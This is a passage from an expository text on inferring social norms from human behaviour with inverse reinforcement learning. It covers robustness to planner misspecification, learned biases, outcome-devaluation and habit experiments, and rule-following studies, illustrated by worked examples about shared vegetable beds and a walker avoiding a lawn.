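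If b is the weight the tenants give to later events, the invented penalty is (1 − b) × 10. With b = 0.99 the penalty is only 0.1, so in this example a small mistake about patience produces a small norm. If the learner assumes perfect choices, a small change in b can greatly change the penalty it infers. Error-free tenants with b = 0.61 all plant, and the learner needs no norm to explain their choices. At b = 0.59 none of them plant, and the learner infers a penalty of more than 4.

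The next year, the tenants can commit in January to planting in April. In January both the planting and the harvest lie in the future, so planting looks worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2, and about 88 of the 100 commit. A patient person would make the same choice in both months, so a learner that considered the possibility of bias could detect it from this reversal. But this learner's planner is fixed, so it infers a penalty of 2 for planting with a commitment and 5 for planting without one. The difference of 3 looks like a norm that people should book their beds in advance, which is a rule in many real gardens.

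### What each planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes, g the demonstrator's real planner, and R\* the true reward. The learner observes the policy g(R\*) and returns a reward R_H that would explain it if f were correct:

f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The assumed planner f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every reward that the learner could return in this way is equivalent to the true one:

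f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that the learner finds an equivalent reward when its assumption is correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same best policies, which is enough for a robot that can always carry out the best policy. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the robot may have to use a policy that isn't the best. Two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ only by positive rescaling, shaping, and *redistribution*, which moves an action's reward between its possible outcomes without changing the average.

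A lemma in the paper makes it fairly easy to find the harmless mistakes. Provided that f works when it is correct, f is robust to a different planner g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

where t always turns a reward into an equivalent one. This explains why a wrong β is harmless by either standard. Doubling β changes a Boltzmann policy in the same way as doubling the reward, and a doubled reward ranks policies in the same order. The tenants' impatience in April has the same effect as subtracting 5 from the reward for planting, which changes the best policy.

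| Assumed planner | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any real planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the demonstrator also values keeping its choices random) | Some, but they are hard to describe | A wrong weight on randomness |

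The optimality model does so badly because it returns the same policy for all rewards that have the same optimal policies. Replacing a reward with an equivalent one never changes the model's output, so no other planner can satisfy the lemma.

The Boltzmann model is much more tolerant by the weaker standard, since the errors can follow almost any pattern as long as the best action remains the most common. Suppose the tenants have b = 0.8. Planting then looks worth 2 to them in April, 88 tenants plant, and the learner wrongly infers a norm that penalizes planting by 2. The inferred value of planting is still 4 − 2 = 2, so the learner's robot will correctly plant the beds. But if the block adds herb beds, where planting costs 6 and the harvest is worth 7, the inferred value will be 7 − 6 − 2 = −1, and the robot will wrongly leave them empty.

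A similar caution applies to β. The guarantee covers the total reward T + N, but if a learner fixes T at its true size, any error in β becomes an error in its estimate of N, as happened with the walker's norm penalty.

### Discount factors and dynamics

None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong dynamics. The proof covers almost any planner that discounts future rewards in the standard way. Skalse and Abate found the result for γ surprising because researchers often choose γ rather arbitrarily.

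Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the problem with three states. Suppose someone can walk from the front door to the kitchen either directly or through the living room. We can take any reward for this house, add γx for entering the living room, and subtract x for going on to the kitchen. This is shaping, so the two changes cancel at the front door, and the person behaves the same whatever x is.

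The changes cancel only for someone with that γ. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98 and x is 1,000, so the changes are +980 and −1,000. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 values the detour at 980 − 990 = −10 relative to the original reward, and may treat the living room as forbidden. If x is −1,000, the difference is +10, and the robot may treat the living room as compulsory, even though the person behaves the same way under both rewards.

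Wrong assumptions about the dynamics do the same kind of damage through redistribution. If a crop fails half the time, adding 500 to the reward for success and subtracting 500 from the reward for failure leaves the average reward unchanged. A robot that believes the chance of success is 51% will calculate that these changes add 10 to the average reward for planting.

Choosing the discount factor γ is a real difficulty, even though a critic seems right to object that nobody values entering a living room at 980 and leaving it at −1,000. Skalse and Abate point out that studies of how fast people discount the future disagree widely, so a designer can't look up the correct value.

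### How large the error gets

Robustness in the 2023 sense is all or nothing, so an inferred reward that is very slightly wrong fails. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between rewards. They first remove shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only in those ways, then rescale the result to length 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two resulting rewards. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.7 if they are unrelated.

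This distance also limits regret. If a robot changes its policy to do better under one reward, its loss under the other is at most a constant times the distance, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower limit, so if the distance is large, some such change would cause a large loss.

By this measure, the worst-case error is at least 0.5 for all three planners if γ is even slightly wrong, provided the environment is one in which actions make some difference. Wrong dynamics give the same bound. As in the similar argument about regret, two rewards can lead a demonstrator with the real γ to behave identically but rank policies in opposite orders for a robot with another γ. These rewards are 1 apart, so whichever reward the learner returns is at least 0.5 from one of them.

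A third result concerns errors in the policy itself, such as those from observing someone only a limited number of times. For any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can produce an error in the inferred reward arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if someone is almost indifferent between two actions and takes one of them 50.1% of the time, a miscount of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. A person who is almost indifferent doesn't lose much if a robot gets the choice wrong, but the distance measure doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same length.

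These are all worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that a designer might avoid the problem by limiting the rewards that the learner considers. If the true reward lies in the limited set with a probability of 95%, and the planner is robust within that set, the learner will be about right with a probability of at least 95%. The vegetable-bed example shows how this could work for norms. The learner was given the task and had to infer only a fixed penalty for planting, so a 1% error in b changed the inferred penalty by only 0.1. It is difficult to make the set small enough to exclude reversed living-room rewards without also excluding the norm that people follow.

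Moving the reward to a new setting removes the guarantee even when the assumed planner is correct. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards that explain the same conduct can rank policies in opposite orders when the dynamics or the discount factor change, even by a tiny amount. This is a problem for a norm reward, which is meant to apply to new tasks. Reward inference works best when the reward is used in the setting it was learned from. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24% on the same roads that supplied the data.

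### Learning the planner from data

If any planner a designer writes down will be wrong, an obvious alternative is to learn the planner too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that accounts only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again. Correcting for the wrong bias can therefore be as harmful as correcting for none.

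The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann rules out learning an unrestricted planner along with the reward. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That helps, because one planner then has to explain many policies, but it still allows a demonstrator who wants the opposite of everything and always does the worst thing. They added one of two further assumptions to exclude this:

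- The demonstrator is close to optimal.
- The learner knows the demonstrator's reward for some of the tasks.

The learned planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, the learner first adjusted the network until it reproduced the demonstrator's policies on those tasks. It then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for the remaining tasks until the network's output matched the demonstrator's policies on those too. When no rewards were known, the learner trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

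The demonstrators were simulated agents on a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Two agents were present-biased. The naive one walked towards a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier path to avoid it. A short-sighted agent planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent underestimated its chance of slipping sideways, and an underconfident one overestimated it. These five and an optimal agent each had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model, which made twelve agents in total. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations, and in the tests that allowed known rewards, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

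Shah and colleagues had an optimal planner act on each inferred reward, then scored that reward by how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained.

| Demonstrator | Network trained to be optimal | Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
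| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive present-biased | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive present-biased, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming one. But all four columns use a neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact, slightly smoothed planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the approximation reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it.

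In the full results, the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the five biased demonstrators without noise, beating both learned planners on every one, even though it made no allowance for bias. It scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal agent, so random errors did far more harm than systematic ones in these tests. A likely reason, according to Shah and colleagues, is that a biased agent often still reaches the best square, and a learner that knows the best square can earn nearly the full reward. Finding a norm is harder, because the learner must infer the size of a penalty on something people mostly avoid. Good scores on this grid are therefore weak evidence about whether a learned planner would find norms.

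In a comparison relevant to inferring norms, Shah and colleagues also ran the method for unknown rewards without the near-optimal start, adjusting an untrained network and the rewards together. The resulting pair predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps better than any other method, with 72.4% correct against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. But its inferred reward scored only 2.6% of the maximum. That score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network accounted for all the behavior and the reward held no information about what the demonstrators were pursuing, as in the pure-habit pair. Choosing among these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with the useless reward.

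### Why the theorem still holds

The successful versions are consistent with the theorem because each had information that behaviour cannot supply. The near-optimal start is an assumption about rationality. Later training could move the network away from that start, but the score collapsed without it. Known rewards provide more information, since they show the learner how the planner responds to several different inputs. But someone has to know those rewards, and they can't have been inferred from the same behaviour without another assumption.

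Suppose the tenants also have boxes on their private balconies, with the same costs and harvests, and the designer is sure no norm applies there. If 27 in 100 plant their boxes, a learner that assumes β = 1 can infer that b is 0.5. If 27 in 100 also plant the shared beds, it infers that no norm applies there either. If only 5 in 100 plant the shared beds, it infers a penalty of 1.9, whereas a learner that assumes patience would infer 6.9.

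The balcony boxes do this only if the tenants plan the same way in both places. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may use special rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. The assumption also has to cover norms, because no amount of data from balcony boxes could rule out a planner that reverses only the norm. To rule it out with data, a designer would need tasks in which the norm reward is already known. Otherwise the designer has to assume that people treat norms much as they treat other things they value.

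### When a bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrationality can reveal what people want, rather than hiding it as noise would.

A learner might not know whether the tenants value the harvest at 7 or at 10. Patient tenants who never err will plant in either case, so the learner can't infer the value from their choice. Tenants with b = 0.65 will plant if the harvest is worth 10, because 6.5 is more than 6, but not if it is worth 7, because 4.55 is less than 6. A learner that knows about this bias can therefore tell the two cases apart from a single choice. A learner that assumes the tenants are patient will instead take a choice not to plant as evidence of a norm.

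Chan and colleagues measured this with *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing a policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They proved that in some environments a rational demonstrator's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational planner's policy reveals it completely. They proved the same for Boltzmann rationality in a choice between two actions. A perfectly rational person always takes the better action, however small its advantage, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger its advantage, so the size of the advantage can be inferred from how often they choose it.

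Their experiments covered eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. In 20 small random environments, the learner was given the demonstrator's exact planning method and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. For every kind except loss aversion, at least one setting made the reward easier to identify after 30 steps of observation than rational behaviour did. Many other settings made it harder, especially extreme ones.

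The clearest result came from a driving simulation in which a car had to merge and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they didn't, so the learner gained 0.696 units.

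This works only if the learner models the demonstrator's bias correctly. When the demonstrator was systematically irrational and the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality, the learner's inferences could be worse than its initial guess. On one grid, a short-sighted agent walked to a small reward because it couldn't see the larger one, and the learner inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal.

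Approximate knowledge of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming one form of short-sightedness also helped when the demonstrator had another. These results are compatible with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, in which the slightest error in γ removes the guarantee, because the theorems concern the worst among all possible rewards, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a few dozen ordinary ones. For a designer with a short list of plausible norms, the experiments are probably the better guide, provided the list includes the true norm.

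Chan and colleagues simulated all these demonstrators because scoring an inference about a real person requires knowing that person's true reward. Researchers can learn that reward only by making assumptions about the person's biases.

### Estimating the bias when the reward is known

If the reward is known, a learner can estimate the bias instead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention. In its model, a driver plans perfectly within a picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. Objects that matter to the plan are more likely to be included, but each driver also has habits of attention, such as a tendency to overlook ice.

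In a small grid version, drivers received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for hitting a cone, and a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on ice slid sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies and tried to recover each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. They recovered the tendencies towards ice and cones well, but the one for parked cars was harder to recover because the penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to it, whatever their tendency.

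They also used standard inverse reinforcement learning to try to explain the behaviour of a driver who overlooks ice. The learner had the true rewards and could adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. It could also add a bonus for driving on ice, which would model the driver as liking ice. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

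So a poor fit can reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. It did here because the extra reward could take only a few simple forms. If the reward had included a separate number for every action in every state, the learner could have matched how often the driver made each move in each position, using the same logarithm trick that fits any demonstrator. Limiting norms to a few simple forms therefore gives a designer a check on the planner, but the check can miss a wrong one, as it did with the vegetable beds in the first year, when a single penalty fitted the tenants exactly.

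Banerjee and colleagues then tested their method on ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, with simulated drivers controlling one car. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three tendencies in how a driver attends to other vehicles. The method holds the reward and the list of possible tendencies fixed, and it assumes the driver keeps the same mental picture of the road for a whole trip. They have not yet tested it on human drivers, and they leave estimating rewards and attention together to later work.

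Economists have a longer tradition of estimating beliefs and preferences together. The survey by Rawat and Rust keeps fixed the premise that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so an apparent mistake must reflect either an unusual preference or an unusual belief. Tenants who expected to lose half their crop to slugs would value planting at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 in April, just like the present-biased tenants, and a learner that assumed their beliefs were accurate would again infer a penalty of 5. The two groups could be separated by asking the tenants how much they expect to lose to slugs, which might be quicker than offering the January commitment. The commitment would also separate them, because the pessimists would still value planting at −1 and most of them would refuse.

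## Changing the situation to separate norm, bias and habit

The January commitment separates two groups of tenants who behave alike in April. Changing the situation can also help an observer tell whether a norm, a bias or a habit explains the walker's detour round the lawn. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the rival explanations. Each one needs a planner and a norm reward definite enough to give every choice a probability.
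2. Look for a change in the situation for which the explanations give different probabilities.
3. Make that change and leave everything else alone.
4. For any two explanations, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what the demonstrator then did.

The last step is Bayes' rule. The third is an experiment, which old records can only sometimes replace. Bellot and colleagues assume a competent agent that acts optimally, and work out when an observer can rule out a decision in a changed environment before the change is made. Their condition is easier to meet if the circumstances the change would impose are already common in the records. If the owner opens the lawn to everybody on Sundays, a log of Sundays may be enough. If the owner has never opened it, somebody will have to ask the owner to do so.

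### A longer way round

Suppose the observer can move the far end of the path, so that going round takes d more steps than crossing. Until now d has been 2. If the walker respects a norm, crossing is worth −4 − c and going round is worth −(4 + d). For a Boltzmann-rational walker, the log-odds of going round are then

β(c − d)

If the walker has no norm but imagines each grass step as k times as bad as it is, crossing seems to be worth −(2 + 2k), and the log-odds are

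β((2k − 2) − d)

A habitual walker doesn't compare the routes, so d makes no difference, at least at first.

With d = 2, the walker went round on 27 mornings out of 30. The observer raises d to 4, and over the next 30 mornings the walker goes round on only 15. The log-odds have fallen from 2.2 to 0. If there is a norm, log-odds of 0 mean that c equals d, so c = 4. The earlier mornings then give β × 2 = 2.2, so β = 1.1. The observer could not have separated β from c using the first detour alone.

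Under the bias explanation, the two sets of mornings give 2k − 2 = 4, so k = 3, with the same β. The bias explanation then fits both sets exactly as well as the norm does. Other values of d won't separate the two explanations, since 2k − 2 appears in the bias formula where c appears in the norm formula.

This result counts against only the habit explanation. A habitual walker who slips on 3 mornings in 30 should still have gone round on about 27. The observed 15 mornings favour a norm with c = 4 over this habit by about 4.5 million to 1. That ratio overstates the support for the norm, because the observer chose c after seeing the result. But the ratio would still be about a million to 1 if the norm explanation had treated every frequency as equally likely beforehand.

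If the walker had hardly reacted to the longer path, the observer would have learned much less. With a norm penalty of 20 and a β of about 0.12, the walker would still go round on about 26 mornings in 30, and that behaviour is hard to tell from a habit.

A habit should also persist only for a while after the situation changes. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and changes course when he realises his mistake. A walker might notice the longer path within a week, so only the first few mornings test for a habit.

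### Four changes and what each explanation predicts

The observer could make other changes. The table shows how many mornings out of 30 the walker is expected to go round, using β = 1.1, c = 4 and k = 3. Without any change, the number is 27 in every column.

| Change | Norm | Bias | Habit (at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detour grows from 2 extra steps to 4 | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| The walker learns that the grass is firm and dry | 27 | 3 | 27 |
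| The owner permits crossing | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Nobody is watching | 27 if the walker respects the rule for its own sake, 3 if only other people's reactions matter | 27 | 27 |

Lengthening the detour singles out the habit, giving the walker new information about the ground singles out the bias, and giving permission singles out the norm. Removing the onlookers distinguishes between two reasons for respecting a norm, so it isn't a general test for one. A walker who cares about both reasons would fall between 3 and 27.

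Each number depends on the change affecting only what it is meant to affect. If the rule exists to protect soft turf, it may lapse once the walker learns that the ground is firm, and then the norm column in the second row is wrong. The walker also has to believe that nobody is watching, which is hard to arrange because the observer needs to see the result. Finally, the numbers depend on β staying at 1.1, which means that the walker is as careful after the change as before it.

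### Eight crossings in ten

The observer restores the path to its old length. The owner then tells the walker that everyone is welcome to cross, and over the next ten mornings the walker crosses eight times.

If the walker was respecting a norm, permission removes the penalty. With c = 0, the log-odds of going round are 1.1 × (0 − 2) = −2.2, so the walker crosses with a probability of 0.9. If the walker was biased, permission leaves k at 3, and the probability of crossing is still 0.1. The probabilities of eight crossings and two detours, in whatever order they came, are

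norm: 0.9⁸ × 0.1²

bias: 0.1⁸ × 0.9²

Dividing the first by the second gives 9⁸ / 9² = 9⁶, or about 531,000 to 1 in favour of the norm. An observer who first thought the bias a thousand times more probable than the norm should now think the norm about 531 times more probable.

That much confidence isn't justified, because the calculation assumes that a biased walker learns nothing about the ground from being given permission. The walker might reason that no owner would invite people onto a bog. If there is a 1% chance that permission corrected the bias this way, the ratio drops to about 100 to 1. Observing more mornings can't raise it above that, because a walker whose bias was corrected crosses as often as one whose norm has lapsed. In practice, uncertainty about what the change affected will often matter more than the number of observations.

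### Deference to whoever spoke last

Another possible explanation, not on the list, is that the walker has no view about the grass and defers to whoever spoke about it last. Years ago a gardener said to keep off, and since then the walker's planner has added an imaginary penalty of 4 to crossing. The penalty disappears when the owner says to go ahead.

The deferential walker takes the detour on 27 mornings in 30 when it is short and 15 in 30 when it is long, and crosses nine times in ten after the owner gives permission. These probabilities are the same as under the norm, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. An observer who thought deference half as likely as a norm before the experiments should still think so afterwards.

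A robot that learns from the walker needs to know whether the walker respects a norm or merely defers. If there is a norm, the robot should keep off other lawns whose owners haven't said anything. Otherwise, the norm reward N is 0 and the robot should cross them.

Another change can separate respect for the owner's rule from deference. A passing stranger, who has no say over the lawn, tells the walker to keep off. A walker who respects the owner's rule should keep crossing, and a deferential one should go back to the path. But if the walker keeps crossing, someone can still propose that the walker defers only to people who sound like the owner.

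Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that there will always be other explanations that fit the demonstrator's behavior, because each new response only adds to the policy being explained. An experiment can rule out explanations that someone has listed, but choosing which ones to list still involves an assumption about the demonstrator.

### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists have long used this method to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a result or out of habit. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward unattractive, and then checks whether the animal still performs the action. It should stop if it was acting for the reward and continue if it was acting out of habit.

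Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in a control group. During the test, pressing the lever produced no food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control rats, whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within each session.

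Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't account for the difference between them, and a later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have already known something about what pressing used to produce.

A later experiment shows how such a test can go wrong. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Straight after the session with sugar, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, which doesn't put rats off the sugar. In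 a test without reward the next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much.

An observer could easily have called the first action a habit. But in a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness also cut back on the first action. Apparently they had to taste the sugar to learn that they now disliked it. Similarly, a notice saying that the grass is firm may have no effect until the walker has stood on the grass. An observer who stopped watching before then would record a norm or a habit.

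### Five attempts to create a habit

Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough keep pressing it even when they no longer want the food. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in people. Only one earlier study, by Tricomi and colleagues, had shown it in humans, and the last two experiments in the table closely copied that study.

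| What participants worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training | How the researchers removed the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to either wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnected one wrist |
| Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed one earpiece |
| Fictitious coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Announced a stock market crash |
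| Chocolates and corn chips | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | Let participants eat their fill of one snack |
| Chocolates and popcorn | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | Let participants eat their fill of one snack |

Longer training did not reliably make people persist more in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. In the fourth experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, but the two groups were about equally sensitive to the loss of value.

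This doesn't show that the walker has no habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Someone who has gone round the same lawn for years has had much longer than three days to form one. Habits can also depend on place. In a field experiment they describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. An observer who fences off part of the path to lengthen it may therefore remove the cue along with the short route, and miss the habit.

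Participants did keep responding to some extent for things that had lost their value, especially in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues point out that either a stronger habit or weaker control by goals can cause this, and that behaviour alone can't show which. They suggest that brain imaging might distinguish the two. Behaviour therefore leaves the same kind of ambiguity within the planner as it did in the walker's case.

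Other researchers repeated the snack experiment and found that most participants didn't adjust their responses in either training group. They concluded that the task must create habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants simply still wanted the food. People could save it for later, or keep pressing because they were bored.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one of the two outcomes by making it a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their responses and 36 adjusted them much less. The 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions. Longer training should have strengthened any habit, but it was associated with more adjustment. Of the 52 people with three days of training, 40 clearly adjusted their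 responses, compared with 31 of the 55 who had one day.

The earlier researchers had checked that the snack became less attractive on average, but an average can fall while some people's appetite stays the same. Likewise, to learn why a particular walker goes round, a researcher should check that this walker heard and believed the permission.

The other standard test for habits changes the situation so that the action now prevents the reward. It has had no more success in people, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). Time pressure has worked better, though not with every test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups in the same way for six days (1,440 trials) to respond to pictures of buildings by choosing a telephone or a bicycle. One group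 of 28 people then had to swap the responses for two of the four buildings. They often gave the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, and these errors were 28 percentage points less frequent when they had more than a second.

The other group, of 29, had to withhold responses that led to an outcome they no longer wanted. Their slips didn't fall with more time, and if anything rose slightly, partly because two participants seem to have done the opposite of what they were told. Memory also complicated the result, because this group's knowledge of which building led to which outcome had dropped from 93% to 79% before the test, and people who remembered less tended to discriminate less between wanted and unwanted outcomes. A measure that corrects for how readily people responded at all did fall with more time in both groups, but much more steeply in the group that swapped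 responses. The same training can therefore look strongly habitual or hardly habitual, depending on the test.

In the lawn example, an experimenter could apply these results by making the walker late. Being late makes each step more of a nuisance, so a walker who weighs the routes should cross the lawn more often. A habitual walker with no time to think should go round it as before.

### Waiting for a light that guards nothing

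Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed a laboratory task that closely resembles the case of the driver who waits at an empty crossroads. Participants guide a stick figure past five traffic lights. The instructions state that the rule is to wait for green, but waiting costs participants money and nobody punishes those who cross on red. In their university laboratory, 62.5% of participants followed the rule.

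In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) simplified this task and ran a series of experiments with 14,034 people, most of them online. Each participant moves a circle to a single red light and then to a finishing line. The starting balance of 20 units, worth one dollar, drops by one unit every second, and the light turns green after 12 seconds. Participants act alone and anonymously, and going early harms no one. Those who waited for green gave up about 48% of what they could have earned.

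Participants may not have understood that waiting lost them money. To make this clearer, the researchers asked some of them two questions about earnings before the task. Of those who were asked, 57.8% followed the rule, compared with 70.0% of those who weren't. Inattention may therefore explain some of the waiting, although the questions could also have made people think harder about whether to obey.

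Repeating the task gives a further reason to doubt that the rest was a mistake. People who had misjudged how much waiting would cost them should have waited less after watching their balance run down. But among 239 people who answered the questions and did the task three times alone, 49.8% waited the first time, 63.2% the second and 59.0% the third.

Habit could also explain why people wait, since most adults have stopped at thousands of red lights. Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross above a grey waiting area, and 59.7% still waited. They also describe a task with no waiting, where the rule is to put balls in a blue bucket even though a yellow one pays more. Across five countries, 56% of 1,138 participants followed this rule. A habit of stopping at red lights can't explain these results, though a broader habit of doing as instructed could.

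The researchers then varied what participants believed about other people. The share who said they would follow the rule was 35% when no more than a fifth of others disapproved of breaking it, and 56% when more than four fifths did. Pooling this experiment with a later one, Gächter and colleagues estimate that 22% to 23% follow the rule whatever others do or think, and they treat this as evidence of respect for the rule itself. People whose choice depends on others' views also count towards the norm reward N.

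In a last set of experiments, they added ordinary reasons to obey, one at a time. The rate was 55% without any. It rose to 61% when breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% risk of losing all earnings barely changed it, and a 90% risk brought it to 78%. More than half the participants were thus already following the rule before it protected anyone or carried a penalty. (Penalties that an observer sees other people impose are a separate kind of evidence.)

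These experiments come close to isolating a norm reward, but because the experimenter states the rule, participants may simply be doing what the experimenter seems to want. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it isn't a flaw, because a rule is a demand for certain behaviour and they set out to study how people respond to one. That is reasonable for their purpose, but less reassuring for a learner that has to decide what a robot should inherit. Someone who obeys whoever gave the last instruction would also wait regardless of what others think, so pure deference most easily explains the unconditional followers, who look like the best evidence of respect for the rule.

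### Choosing a route before the doubt is gone

A robot often has to act before anyone has run all these tests. Let q be the probability that the walker respects a norm with c = 4, and suppose that otherwise there is no norm. With the original detour of 2 extra steps, going round is worth −6 in either case. Crossing is worth −8 if the norm exists and −4 if it doesn't, which averages −4 − 4q. Going round is therefore better when

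−6 > −4 − 4q, or q > ½

The robot should comply with a suspected norm when the norm's probability, q, is greater than d/c, where d is the length of the detour in steps and c is the penalty for a violation. If the detour were 2 steps and the penalty 20, a probability just above 10% would be enough. If the detour were 4 steps and the penalty 4, the robot would gain nothing by going round, even if the norm were certain.

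When the evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations, the robot's route depends on its designer's prior. For example, suppose two designers have seen the same mornings, which show only the walker's response to the longer detour and practically rule out habit. The first designer began with 50% on a norm, 30% on a bias and 20% on a habit. Updating correctly raises the norm to 62.5%, so this designer's robot goes round. The second began with 30% on a norm, 50% on a bias and 20% on a habit. The same correct update raises the norm to only 37.5%, so this designer's robot crosses.

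The owner's permission would bring these two designers closer to agreement because it favours the norm over the bias so strongly. It wouldn't help a designer who considers deference a plausible explanation. If a norm and deference started out equally probable and are the only explanations left, q is exactly ½, and the robot has no reason to prefer either route on a lawn whose owner has said nothing.

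A designer who doesn't trust any prior can instead limit the possible loss. If a norm about grass can only forbid crossing and never require it, then N for crossing is zero or negative, and a robot that always goes round loses at most 2 steps a trip, whatever the walker's motives. A robot that always crosses loses c − 2 whenever c is more than 2, and nothing in the walker's behaviour sets an upper limit on c. The earlier proof that no policy can guarantee less regret than a coin toss doesn't apply here, because it depended on a reversed reward that made crossing much better than going round, and the assumption that norms only forbid rules out that reward.

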